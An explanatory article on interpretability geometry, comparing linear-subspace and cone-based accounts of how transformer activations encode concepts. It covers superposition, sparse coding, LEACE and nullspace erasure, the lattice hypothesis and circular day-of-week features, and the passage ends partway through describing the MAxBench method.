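# Linear Subspaces or Sparse Unions of Cones: How Transformer Activations Represent Concepts

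## Directions, subspaces, cones and unions of cones

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into vectors that it computes with. At each token position, every layer has a vector, a long list of numbers, called the activation at that layer and position. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the layers at one position share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds to it. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the residual stream encodes little more than the current token at the first layer, and at the last layer one fixed matrix turns it into scores for the next token. The layers in between add the results of the model's computation.

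Activations encode some properties that people have words for, such as whether the text is French, a noun is plural, or a request is harmful. Interpretability researchers call any such property a "concept" or "feature", but they disagree about which set of vectors corresponds to a concept being present. Some say it is a line through the origin or a linear subspace, while others say it is a cone or a very large collection of narrow cones.

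The evidence comes mostly from three operations on an activation h. To read a concept, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that usually compares the inner product ⟨b, h⟩ with a threshold, for some vector b. To steer the model, they replace h with h + αv, where v is a vector for the concept and α sets the strength, and observe how the output changes. Ablation removes a component of h. Its simplest form removes the component along v by replacing h with h − (⟨v, h⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩)v, and researchers then check what the model can no longer do.

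Most of this work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The phrase is used loosely and has become popular. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used it in 2025, against 11 in 2023. They distinguish a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are), which they note is harder to falsify. They also distinguish three things a linear claim can mean for a concept that comes in contrasting pairs: the differences within pairs lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, or adding a vector can change it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) likewise finds no consensus on the right formulation. It describes a stricter one, in which the representation of two features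 is the sum of their representations and scaling a feature scales its vector.

We can infer little about the shape of a concept's representation from a good probe score. A linear probe with a threshold divides the space into two halves, and sets of many different shapes fit inside one half. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the practical point that classes can be linearly separable without any consistent direction for moving an activation from one class to another.

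### The sets and their formulas

A direction is a vector with its length ignored. It defines a line if multiples of both signs are included, and a ray if only one sign is. The other sets in the table generalise lines and rays. In the table, v1 to vm are fixed vectors, and the last three columns show whether each set is closed under an operation, meaning that applying the operation to members of the set always gives a member.

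| Set | Members | Negation | Addition | Positive scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | a·v, any real a | yes | yes | yes |
| Ray | a·v, a ≥ 0 | no | yes | yes |
| Linear subspace | a1·v1 + … + am·vm, any real weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Affine subspace away from the origin | c + s, with s in a linear subspace S and c outside S | no | no | no |
| Cone | a1·v1 + … + am·vm, all weights ≥ 0 | not in general | yes | yes |
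| Sparse union of cones | sums as for the cone, with at most k weights above zero | not in general | not in general | yes |

The vectors v1 to vm are called the generators of the cone. In a sparse union, they usually form a longer list called a dictionary, whose members are called atoms. The atoms with nonzero weight for a given activation are its active set. Each choice of k atoms gives one cone, so the number of cones grows quickly. A dictionary of 1,000 atoms with k = 3 gives 166,167,000 cones.

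Some cones are closed under negation, although cones in general are not. The vectors v and −v generate a full line. Three vectors of equal length in a plane, at 120° to one another, generate the entire plane, since the negative of each is the sum of the other two.

### A small example

The activation x = 2·v1 − v2 = (1.4, −0.8) lies in the span of the unit vectors v1 = (1, 0) and v2 = (0.6, 0.8), so a subspace model represents it exactly. A cone model with the same vectors cannot, because the weight on v2 is negative.

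The point in the cone nearest to x is (1.4, 0), at distance 0.8. It uses only v1, with weight ⟨v1, x⟩ = 1.4. The remainder, (0, −0.8), has inner product 0 with v1 and −0.64 with v2, so adding any positive weight on v2 would increase the distance. Setting the negative weight to zero and keeping the other weight unchanged gives (2, 0), which is farther from x, at distance 1.

*Information Processing by Neuron Populations in the Central Nervous System* (Nilsson, 2026) gives the general rule behind this check. It covers biological neurons, whose excitatory connections cannot have negative strength, but the geometry is the same. Every vector has exactly one nearest point in a closed convex cone. The remainder, which is the vector minus that point, is perpendicular to the point and has an inner product of zero or less with every vector in the cone. These two conditions identify the nearest point.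 This is Moreau's decomposition theorem, from 1962. For x, the squared length of 2.6 is the sum of 1.96 for the nearest point and 0.64 for the remainder. The subspace therefore explains all of the activation's squared length, while the cone explains about 75% of it.

Projection onto a subspace is a linear map, but Nilsson notes that projection onto a cone generally isn't. In the example, the nearest cone points to x and v2 are (1.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which add up to (2, 0.8). But x + v2 is (2, 0), which is in the cone and is therefore its own nearest point. So if a researcher splits activations into a "cone part" and a "rest", the parts of two activations may not add up to the parts of their sum.

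With three perpendicular unit vectors e1, e2 and e3 as atoms and k = 1, the sparse union consists of three rays. It contains e1 and e2 but not e1 + e2, which needs two atoms. A convex set contains the whole segment between any two of its members. The union is not convex, because it excludes the midpoint of e1 and e2. The point e1 + e2 has two nearest points in the union, e1 and e2, both at distance 1. With k = 2, the union contains e1 + e2 but not e1 + e2 + e3. With k = 3, it is a single convex cone, the set of all vectors with no negative coordinate.

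### Three questions inside the dispute

Arguments over lines and cones tend to run three separate questions together, and an answer to one of them leaves the other two open.

The negative of a concept vector can have a clear meaning when the concept is a contrast. If v leads from "king" to "queen", −v leads back, so a line is a natural way to represent the concept. The negative is harder to interpret for a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024 researchers found a feature for the bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing it made the model's output turn to the bridge. Lee and colleagues point out that the definition by contrasting pairs does not naturally extend to such a concept, since it is unclear what the opposite of the bridge would be. People who endorse the linear representation hypothesis disagree about this without always noticing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors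 in Language Models* (2026) describes a single direction as something a researcher can add or subtract to control the output, while *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) takes the hypothesis to model each concept as a ray.

The sign of a concept's weight is easy to misread for two reasons. First, subtracting v from an activation that contains 3v leaves 2v, which is still on the ray, so a successful subtraction does not show that negative amounts of the concept exist. Only an edit that goes past zero can test that. Second, the sign depends on the choice of origin. Researchers often subtract an average activation before they extract a concept vector, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does with the average over 100 other concepts. A negative weight may then just mean "less than usual".

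If refusal forms a cone and two different vectors in it each make a model refuse a request, then every nonnegative combination of the two must also produce refusal. Testing only the cone's generators cannot establish this, because a mixture of them might land in a region where the model behaves differently. A subspace claim requires even more evidence, because it covers differences between vectors as well as sums.

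A cone and a sparse union of cones differ in how many generators an activation can combine. A cone with 1,000 generators includes activations that use all 1,000, while a sparse union with k = 3 over the same generators allows at most three at a time. This limit is separate from any restriction on signs. If the weights can take either sign, the limit gives a union of subspaces; if they must be nonnegative, it gives a union of cones. So evidence that few concepts are active at once is not evidence against negative weights, and a finding that weights are never negative does not imply that few of them are large.

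### Two objects called "cone"

The word "cone" appears in two different claims, which differ on what happens when vectors are mixed. One claim is about a single-concept cone, in which every vector is supposed to carry or steer the same concept. Each generator is supposed to do this on its own, and so is any mixture of the generators. Such a cone is convex, and its convexity is a large part of the claim.

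A sparse union of cones describes a whole dictionary of atoms that stand for different concepts. A mixture of a "cat" atom and a "happy" atom is supposed to represent both concepts, not another variant of "cat". Each cone in the union is convex, but the union generally isn't, as the three rays showed. The J-space is a sparse union of cones with one atom for each token in a model's vocabulary. The reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder that limits each activation to k active atoms also form one.

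Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) use "concept cone" in another sense in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, which compares two ways of finding concepts in vision models, one with human labels and one without. Their cone contains all nonnegative sums of an entire dictionary, with no limit on how many atoms take part. It is convex, like a single-concept cone, but it spans many concepts. Membership in it can be close to meaningless, because a dictionary with many more atoms than dimensions may generate the whole space, just as the three vectors at 120° generate the whole plane, and then every vector belongs. Rocchi and colleagues also measure how sparse the combination is, and they argue that none of their metrics suffices by itself.

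By Carathéodory's theorem, any vector in a cone in d dimensions is a nonnegative combination of at most d of the generators. If k is d or more, the sparse union is therefore the full cone, so it is a distinctive hypothesis only when k is well below d.

### Superposition: more concepts than dimensions

A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and language involves far more concepts than any layer has dimensions. Superposition is the proposal that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap somewhat. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) supported this proposal with tiny artificial networks, which represented more features than they had dimensions when the features were rare.

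*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory since then, gives the smallest possible example. A single number, h = f1 − f2, stores two features that are each either 0 or 1, so their vectors are exact negatives of each other. The positive part of h recovers f1 and the positive part of −h recovers f2, unless both features are active, when they cancel and h is 0. If each feature is active independently with probability p, this nonlinear reading explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear reading explains at most 50%, however rare the features are.

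In this example, −v represents a second concept, f2, which need not be the opposite of f1 in any ordinary sense. Steering along −v would at first only weaken f1, and would activate f2 once h fell below zero.

Three nonnegative features can be represented in two dimensions by unit vectors 120° apart. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the inner products of the activation with the three vectors are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, their sum is zero, so the activation cannot be distinguished from one with no active features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a similar example with three colours in two dimensions. Both examples rely on sparsity, meaning that most combinations of features seldom occur.

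The overlap can be small in high dimensions. The Welch bound implies that among n unit vectors in d dimensions, some pair has an inner product of at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))) in absolute value. The bound is 0.5 for three vectors in a plane, which the 120° arrangement attains, but only 0.03 for 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions. Small overlaps still add up when many features are active, and how much they interfere with reading a feature depends on the method used to read it.

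Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear hypothesis into two claims to work out how many dimensions linear recovery needs. The first, linear representation, is that an activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors. The second, linear accessibility, is that an inner product recovers each weight. When at most k of m features are active, a nonlinear method can recover the weights exactly with on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions, while recovery by inner products needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k². Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear recovery and roughly quadruples those needed for recovery by inner products.

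Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a threshold and a simple nonlinearity to each probe makes little difference. This is consistent with the two-features-in-one-number example, because their bound applies when the error must be small on every input with up to k active features, whereas the example averages the error over inputs on which the features rarely coincide. In the dispute about shape, a poor linear probe is weak evidence that a concept is absent, since the activation may be a linear sum of features that the probe cannot separate.

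Their split also explains why the vector used to write a concept into an activation can differ from the one used to read it out. In the small example, v1 and v2 are not perpendicular, so the inner product of x with v1 is 1.4, although the true weight on v1 is 2. The inner product of x with (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to v2, is exactly 2.

### Finding a sparse code

Sparse coding approximates an activation x as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a dictionary v1, …, vn. In the nonnegative version, it minimises ‖x − (a1·v1 + … + an·vn)‖², where no weight is negative and at most k are positive. Trying every possible set of vectors takes too much computation when the dictionary is large, so practical methods relax or approximate the problem.

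Lee and Seung (1996), in *Unsupervised Learning by Convex and Conic Coding*, encoded an image as the nearest point in the cone of a set of learned vectors, which means as a weighted sum with no negative weights. They observed that forbidding negative weights makes many weights exactly zero, even with no explicit limit on how many can be nonzero. On handwritten digits, their conic method learned vectors that look like pen strokes, while a method without the sign constraint learned vectors with no obvious interpretation. Without the constraint, the method only has to find a subspace, and any independent set of the right size spans that subspace equally well. The sign constraint removed most of that freedom in their simulations. However, with 25 vectors per digit, conic coding misclassified 6.8% of 2,007 test images, compared with about 5.5% (111 images) for principal component analysis, the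 standard subspace method.

Finding this nearest point is a nonnegative least squares problem. One way to solve it is to move the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error, set any negative weight to zero, and repeat. At the solution, every atom with positive weight is perpendicular to the remaining error, and every unused atom has an inner product of zero or less with that error. These are the conditions that (1.4, 0) met above.

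Researchers often use greedy pursuit to enforce a limit of k atoms. It starts with no atoms and the whole activation as the error. At each step, it picks the atom with the largest inner product with the error, refits the weights of all the atoms chosen so far, and computes the new error. It stops at k atoms. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses gradient pursuit, a variant that takes less computation, to find the J-space part of an activation. Basis pursuit instead chooses the code with the smallest sum of absolute weights among all codes that rebuild the activation exactly.

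Either method can return a wrong code that fits perfectly. For example, if we add v3 = (0, 1) to the two vectors of the small example, a network could build x = v1 + v3 = (1, 1). Greedy pursuit starts with v2, whose inner product with x is the largest of the three at 1.4. It then adds v1 and arrives at 0.25·v1 + 1.25·v2, which also equals (1, 1). Basis pursuit returns the same code because its weights sum to 1.5, while the true ones sum to 2. Both methods therefore report v2, which the network did not use, and miss v3, which it did.

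Two atoms in two dimensions is the worst setting for recovering the right code, and there are guarantees for better ones. Bhalla and colleagues rely on a classical condition: if all atoms have length 1 and no two have an inner product above 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, an ideal solver finds the right k atoms. With 10,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that some pair has an inner product of at least 0.03 in absolute value, so the condition can hold only for k up to 17, even with the best possible arrangement of atoms. For larger k, a solver may still find the right code, but a small reconstruction error doesn't prove that it has.

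## Gender and number: concepts as directions that can be projected out

The linear account is most exact for concepts with two values, such as male/female and singular/plural. English has many pairs of words that differ in only one such value, such as king and queen, actor and actress, or album and albums. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) formalizes the hypothesis using these counterfactual pairs.

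Their theory covers the last step of a language model, in which a fixed matrix turns the final activation into scores for the next word. Let λ be that activation and γ(y) be the matrix's vector for word y, called its unembedding vector. The probability of y is proportional to exp⟨λ, γ(y)⟩. On this definition, a concept has a linear representation if the difference between the two unembedding vectors points the same way for all of the concept's word pairs. For gender, γ(queen) − γ(king) must equal α·g, where g is a fixed vector and α is a positive number that can vary from pair to pair.

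### From word pairs to reading and steering

The link to reading takes one line of algebra. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log odds are

log(P(queen) / P(king)) = ⟨λ, γ(queen)⟩ − ⟨λ, γ(king)⟩ = α⟨λ, g⟩.

Everything else in the two probabilities cancels, so the inner product with g works as a probe for gender. The same g works for "actor" and "actress", with a different α.

Steering gender requires a vector s that changes gender and leaves other concepts unchanged. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English→French and English→Russian are not separable, because a switch to French rules out a switch to Russian. The vector s, which generally differs from g, must have a positive inner product with g and an inner product of zero with the reading vector of every concept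 separable from gender. Adding c·s to λ then changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by αc⟨s, g⟩ but doesn't change the odds of "King" over "king", because capitalisation is separable from gender.

### A ray of differences, a line of activations

Since α must be positive, the differences in the definition lie on a ray, which Park and colleagues write as Cone(v). They use a ray rather than a subspace because the sign of a difference carries information.

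This does not put them on the cone side of the dispute, which is about activations, because the ray contains differences between word vectors. Its sign depends only on the order in which a researcher lists the two words, so reversing every pair gives the opposite ray. The steering result holds for any real c, and even a claim about positive c alone would imply the result for negative c. If adding s makes "queen" more likely from every starting activation, then subtracting s must make it less likely, because adding s back restores the original activation and must make "queen" more likely.

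The definition doesn't limit activations, for example by requiring that the amount of "female" in them never fall below zero. Without such a limit, there is no real disagreement with the cone account.

### Training leaves the angles open

Projection, erasure and cosine similarity all depend on an inner product, and training does not determine which one to use. If we multiply every unembedding vector γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every final activation λ by the transposed inverse of A, the products ⟨λ, γ(y)⟩ and the model's predictions stay the same, but the angles between word vectors can change. For example, if A sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1), two perpendicular word vectors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) end up at 45° to each other.

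An invertible linear map sends lines to lines, subspaces to subspaces and cones to cones. It does not generally preserve which point in a cone is nearest to a given vector, or whether the remainder is perpendicular. The question of which shape represents a concept is therefore well defined without an inner product, but many of the tests for it require choosing one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a related point, concluding that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

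Park and colleagues choose the inner product by a rule about meaning: causally separable concepts should be perpendicular. To estimate it, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept gives no information about the value of a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for instance, should not help anyone guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption still leaves as many free parameters as the space has dimensions. The simplest choice gives what they call the causal inner product,

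⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. It also gives the steering vector, s = Cov(γ)⁻¹g. An equivalent procedure is to stretch and squeeze the space until the vocabulary has the same spread in every direction, which statisticians call whitening, and then use the ordinary inner product.

### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a 2023 model from Meta. It has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and represents them in 4,096 dimensions. They tested 27 concepts, most of them grammatical, and used only words that are single tokens. This left 63 word pairs for singular/plural, 11 for male/female and 4 for pronoun/possessive.

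For each pair of words, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the pair's own difference pointed that way. They did the same for the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. The real pairs aligned with the concept's direction much better than the random ones for every concept except thing→part (e.g. "bus" and "seats").

The French→Spanish direction, which came from single words, also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. As the theory predicts, the male→female direction did not separate them.

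The steering experiment used 15 prompts after which "king" was the most likely next word. After "Long live the", adding the gender vector at a strength of 0.4 made "queen" the most likely word and removed "king" from the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top two words became "woman" and "queen". Only the unembedding matrix and the conversion to probabilities come after the edit, so the steady rise in the log odds follows from arithmetic. The more informative results are that other concepts hardly changed and that words like "lady" rose along with "queen".

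The theory does not cover intermediate layers, where researchers do most of their probing and steering. It also needs word pairs, and the follow-up paper *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that these cannot define a property like "is an animal" or a category with several values.

### Does orthogonality mean anything?

Under the causal inner product, most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions mostly involved related concepts, such as two verb forms. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) criticize this kind of evidence in both papers, arguing that the orthogonality is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. They also found orthogonality where it should not appear and obtained similar results from random data.

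Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so we should expect a near-zero cosine between meaningless directions just as much as between directions for unrelated concepts. Whitening makes near-zero cosines even more likely because it removes any bias toward a particular direction that all the word vectors share.

The exceptions are also weaker evidence than they look. The concepts verb→-ing and verb→past both start from base forms such as "add". If every word had a random vector of the same length and both concepts used the same verbs, their directions would still have a cosine of about 0.5, because both subtract the same base-form vectors. Some of the pattern among related concepts may therefore reflect shared words.

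Park and colleagues compared the causal inner product, which whitens the space, with the ordinary one. They were surprised that on LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular even under the ordinary inner product. On Gemma-2B, they were nearly perpendicular only under the causal inner product. High dimension alone therefore does not guarantee the result, but the comparison does not rule out that whitening produces it regardless of what the concepts mean.

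The objection weakens the other findings much less. The alignment test already used random pairs as its baseline, and random vectors would not separate French from Spanish passages. The case for a shared gender direction in LLaMA-2 rests on results like these, and the near-zero cosines add little to it. The same caution applies to *When Language Representations Interact*, which studied 28 contrasts between languages in three multilingual models. It found stable linear representations that are largely separable under the same covariance-adjusted inner product. The separability would be convincing if random contrasts scored clearly worse.

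### Nullspace projection

If a concept is a direction, we should be able to delete it. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tried to remove attributes such as gender from word vectors and other representations, so that no linear classifier could predict them better than by always guessing the majority class. They call such data linearly guarded. Earlier work had removed one or a few hand-picked directions, such as "he" minus "she", and later analysis showed that much of the gender information remained.

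Their method, iterative nullspace projection, learns the directions instead:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. For a two-valued attribute, it has one weight vector w.
2. Project every representation onto the nullspace of w, which is the set of vectors perpendicular to w. This classifier now gives the same answer for every input.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected data, and repeat until no classifier beats the majority guess.

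Each round removes at most one dimension. The weight vectors from successive rounds are perpendicular, so all the rounds together are equivalent to a single projection. One round is usually not enough, because several directions can each partially predict the attribute. For gender in word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues report dozens to hundreds of such directions.

That number depends heavily on the procedure, as a comparison with a later method shows, so it is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that gender is represented as a line.

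### LEACE: the smallest edit that works

In 2023, the research group EleutherAI introduced LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which replaces the loop with a formula. It rests on a theorem about when no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess, as measured by cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. For a two-valued concept, this happens if and only if the two groups of activations have the same mean, or equivalently, every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the concept's label.

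If the groups have equal means, no linear predictor can beat a constant one. Cross-entropy is convex, so a linear predictor's average loss within each group is at least the loss at its average score for that group. Because the predictor is linear, that average score is its score at the group's mean, which is the same for every group when the means are equal. Predicting that score for everybody therefore does at least as well. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small linear term along their difference to a constant predictor lowers the loss.

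It is therefore enough to make the means equal. Let δ be the difference between the two group means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, which we take to be invertible. Set b = Σ⁻¹δ. The edit is

r(x) = x − δ·⟨b, x − μ⟩ / ⟨b, δ⟩.

The vector b measures how much of the concept an activation contains, relative to the average, and the edit subtracts that amount along δ. Among all edits that equalise the means by multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant, this one moves the activations least in average squared distance. Like the steering vector of Park and colleagues, b has the form of an inverse covariance matrix times a difference. As a result, the edit, unlike nullspace projection, doesn't depend on the coordinates that training happened to produce.

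Four activations in two dimensions are enough to compare the methods. Their overall mean is (0, 0), the difference between the group means is δ = (2, 0), and b is (2, −2).

| Group | Activation | After one round of nullspace projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (2, 2) |
| Female | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−2, −2) |
| Male | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
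| Male | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (−2, −2) |

The first coordinate minus the second is 1 for every female activation and −1 for every male one, so a classifier with weights (1, −1) separates the groups perfectly. Projecting the activations onto its nullspace disables this classifier, but the group means still differ, at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). A new classifier with its boundary at (2, 2) classifies three of the four activations correctly. A second round removes the remaining direction and sends every activation to (0, 0), which also destroys everything else they encoded.

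LEACE subtracts (1, 0) from each female activation and adds (1, 0) to each male one. This makes the groups identical and leaves the second coordinate unchanged. Deleting the component along δ would also equalise the means, but it would move the activations by an average squared distance of 5 instead of 1.

Nullspace projection thus needed two directions where one was enough, so needing "hundreds of directions" for gender does not prove that gender has hundreds of dimensions. Erasing a concept by removing one dimension is also not evidence that the model represents the concept as a line. LEACE can erase any two-valued label this way, even one assigned by coin toss, because the means of the two classes differ by a single vector.

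### What the guarantee leaves open

Two groups with equal means can still be distinguishable. Suppose that along some direction all singular nouns sit at 0, while half the plural nouns sit at −1 and half at +1. Both means are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the coordinate separates singular from plural perfectly. If the two groups are equally large, even a linear classifier with its threshold at 0.5 labels 75% of the nouns correctly, compared with 50% for a constant guess. The theorem still holds, because it covers cross-entropy and similar losses, not accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues define guarding by accuracy, which is a stricter standard and may explain some of the additional directions their method removes.

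They also warn that guarding can hold over a whole dataset but fail within part of it. For example, a classifier may be unable to recover gender from biographies in general but still recover it from nurses' biographies. To address this, they train each round's classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession.

In a transformer, the later layers are the most important nonlinear readers. A layer can compute something like the square in the example and write the result back into the residual stream, where a linear probe can read it again. Attention, which moves information between token positions, can also bring the concept back from positions the researcher did not edit. EleutherAI's researchers addressed this with concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer, though each erasure is still guaranteed to prevent only linear prediction.

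According to EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a variant of LEACE that uses each activation's true label during the edit can increase the information available to nonlinear readers. For example, suppose one group has activations 0 and 2, and the other has 0, 2, 2 and 2. Both values occur in both groups, so neither identifies the group with certainty. Subtracting each group's own mean gives −1 and 1 for the first group, and −1.5 and 0.5 for the second. The means are now equal, but each value occurs in only one group and therefore identifies it.

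### Thresholds and half-spaces: the lattice hypothesis

A gender direction alone does not determine which activations count as female. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) keeps linear directions and adds a threshold to each. An object with vector v has an attribute, such as "can fly", if ⟨v, d⟩ ≥ τ, where d is the attribute's direction and τ is its threshold. The vectors that meet this condition form a half-space. A concept is a set of attributes, and its region is the intersection of their half-spaces. For example, the region for "bird of prey" is the intersection of the regions for "bird" and "predator".

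If the attribute directions are linearly independent, shifting the origin once makes every threshold zero. Xiong points out that the region is then a cone, so an account built entirely on linear directions also produces cones. These differ from the cones that a dictionary generates. For example, if v1 and v2 from the small example are attribute directions with thresholds at zero, the activation x = 2·v1 − v2 has inner products of 1.4 and 0.2 with them. It therefore lies in the region and has both attributes, even though it lies outside the cone that v1 and v2 generate. Whether x "contains" the second concept depends on whether the researcher tests for it with a probe or decomposes x into a sum of concept vectors.

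Half-space cones are also very wide. With two attributes in 4,096 dimensions, a half-space cone includes the 4,094-dimensional subspace of vectors perpendicular to both directions, while a cone generated by two atoms has at most two dimensions.

Xiong tested the hypothesis on animals, plants, foods, events and cognition from WordNet, a database of English words arranged in a hierarchy. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the attributes and labelled the objects, so the reference answers are a language model's judgments. The tested models were LLaMA3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, all released before 2025. Xiong averaged each object's final-layer vectors and estimated each attribute's direction by multiplying an inverse covariance matrix by a difference in means, much as LEACE does.

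Thresholded directions recovered the attributes with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) between 69.7 and 83.2, compared with 45.0 to 50.1 for random directions. Scores were highest for animals and plants, and events scored lowest in all three models. Xiong also used the attributes to predict which concepts fall under which others, with F1 scores up to 77.1. On this task, the method beat a baseline built on averages in every case except Mistral-7B on plants, where it scored 57.1 against the baseline's 60.5.

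The attribute results support the half-spaces, at least as a way of reading concepts. They are weaker support for the lattice, a structure in which any two concepts have a most specific concept above them and a most general one below them. Xiong proves that thresholded directions always produce a lattice, but so does any table of yes/no attributes, even a random one. Golechha and colleagues raised a similar objection about orthogonality, which Xiong does not cite. The score for whether one concept falls under another compares how strongly the two concepts project onto each attribute. It doesn't use the thresholds, so it does not test whether one region contains the other.

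Combining concepts gave mixed results. The concept above "dog" and "wolf" gave sensible terms such as "predator" and "canine". The concept below "horse" and "zebra" should contain only things that are both, but it gave "horse", "pony" and "stallion".

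## Days, years and animals: concepts with many values

One vector can represent the contrast between "king" and "queen". The day of the week is harder to represent because it has seven values that form a cycle. On a line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends even though they are consecutive days. The concept "animal" has many more values, and they have no natural order.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) showed that some language models arrange days and months in circles. Its measurements are dated because they come from GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, but later work still relies on its definition and example.

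### When a feature needs more than one dimension

Plotting two unrelated features against each other always gives a two-dimensional cloud, so such a cloud does not prove that a concept needs two dimensions. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if researchers can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

- a and b are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of place names might be.
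- The inputs fall into two groups that do not overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them. A code that gives each breed of dog its own axis has this form.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it. A continuous circle is irreducible because its horizontal coordinate restricts the vertical one to at most two values, and no straight line contains more than two of its points. Seven separate points on a circle are a borderline case, since a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the data. In practice, Engels and colleagues use two graded measures: the lowest mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations, and the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a line.

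To find candidates, Engels and colleagues clustered sparse autoencoder atoms that point in similar directions, then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. Out of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two measures. Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features they could interpret, and they don't know why.

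The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, the axes with the most variation after the first. The first component measured intensity, which set the radius of the circle, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the overall shape is perhaps best thought of as a cone. This cone is a hollow surface. A vector on the surface stays there when scaled up or down, but adding the vectors for two different days gives a point inside the cone. The surface is not a convex cone for this reason, although the nonnegative sums of its vectors fill one.

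### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues then asked the models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, or what month comes four months after January. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125, and GPT-2 got only 8 and 10. GPT-2 had the circles but could not do the task, so finding a circle in a model's activations does not show that the model computes with it.

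Engels and colleagues found causal evidence in Mistral and Llama. They fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the activations at the day or month token to points on a circle. They then moved the activation to the point for another day or month and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. For example, moving Monday to Friday in "two days from Monday" should change the answer from Wednesday to Sunday. In the early layers, this shifted the models' outputs towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

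This shows that a plane can encode the day of the week, but the experiment would have worked just as well if the seven points had formed some other pattern in that plane. A further experiment on Mistral gives more information about the shape. Engels and colleagues tested points at many angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius, and concluded that the model uses the angle to determine the day. If so, the points that count as Friday form a wedge with its tip at the centre, and most of that wedge lies off the circle. They also found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" are represented between Monday and Tuesday, so the positions between the days are also meaningful.

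### MAxBench: testing a concept by sampling from it

Countries and animals have no obvious circle to look for, so Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, developed a test that works for any shape. They draw random points from the set that supposedly represents a concept, steer a model to each point, and check whether the model writes about the concept and whether it covers the concept's full range. They tested animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years on Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, and on the newer Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-4B.

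For each value of a concept, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending with that value, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt". Appapogu and colleagues removed the final word and recorded the activation just before it, at one layer per model. The activations therefore reflect a word the model is about to write, and their geometry may differ from that of activations for a word it has just read.

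They write the points of an affine subspace as Lq + b, where the columns of L are perpendicular unit vectors and q lists their weights. For the offset b they use the average of all the concept's activations. They compare five ways to find L:

- principal component analysis;
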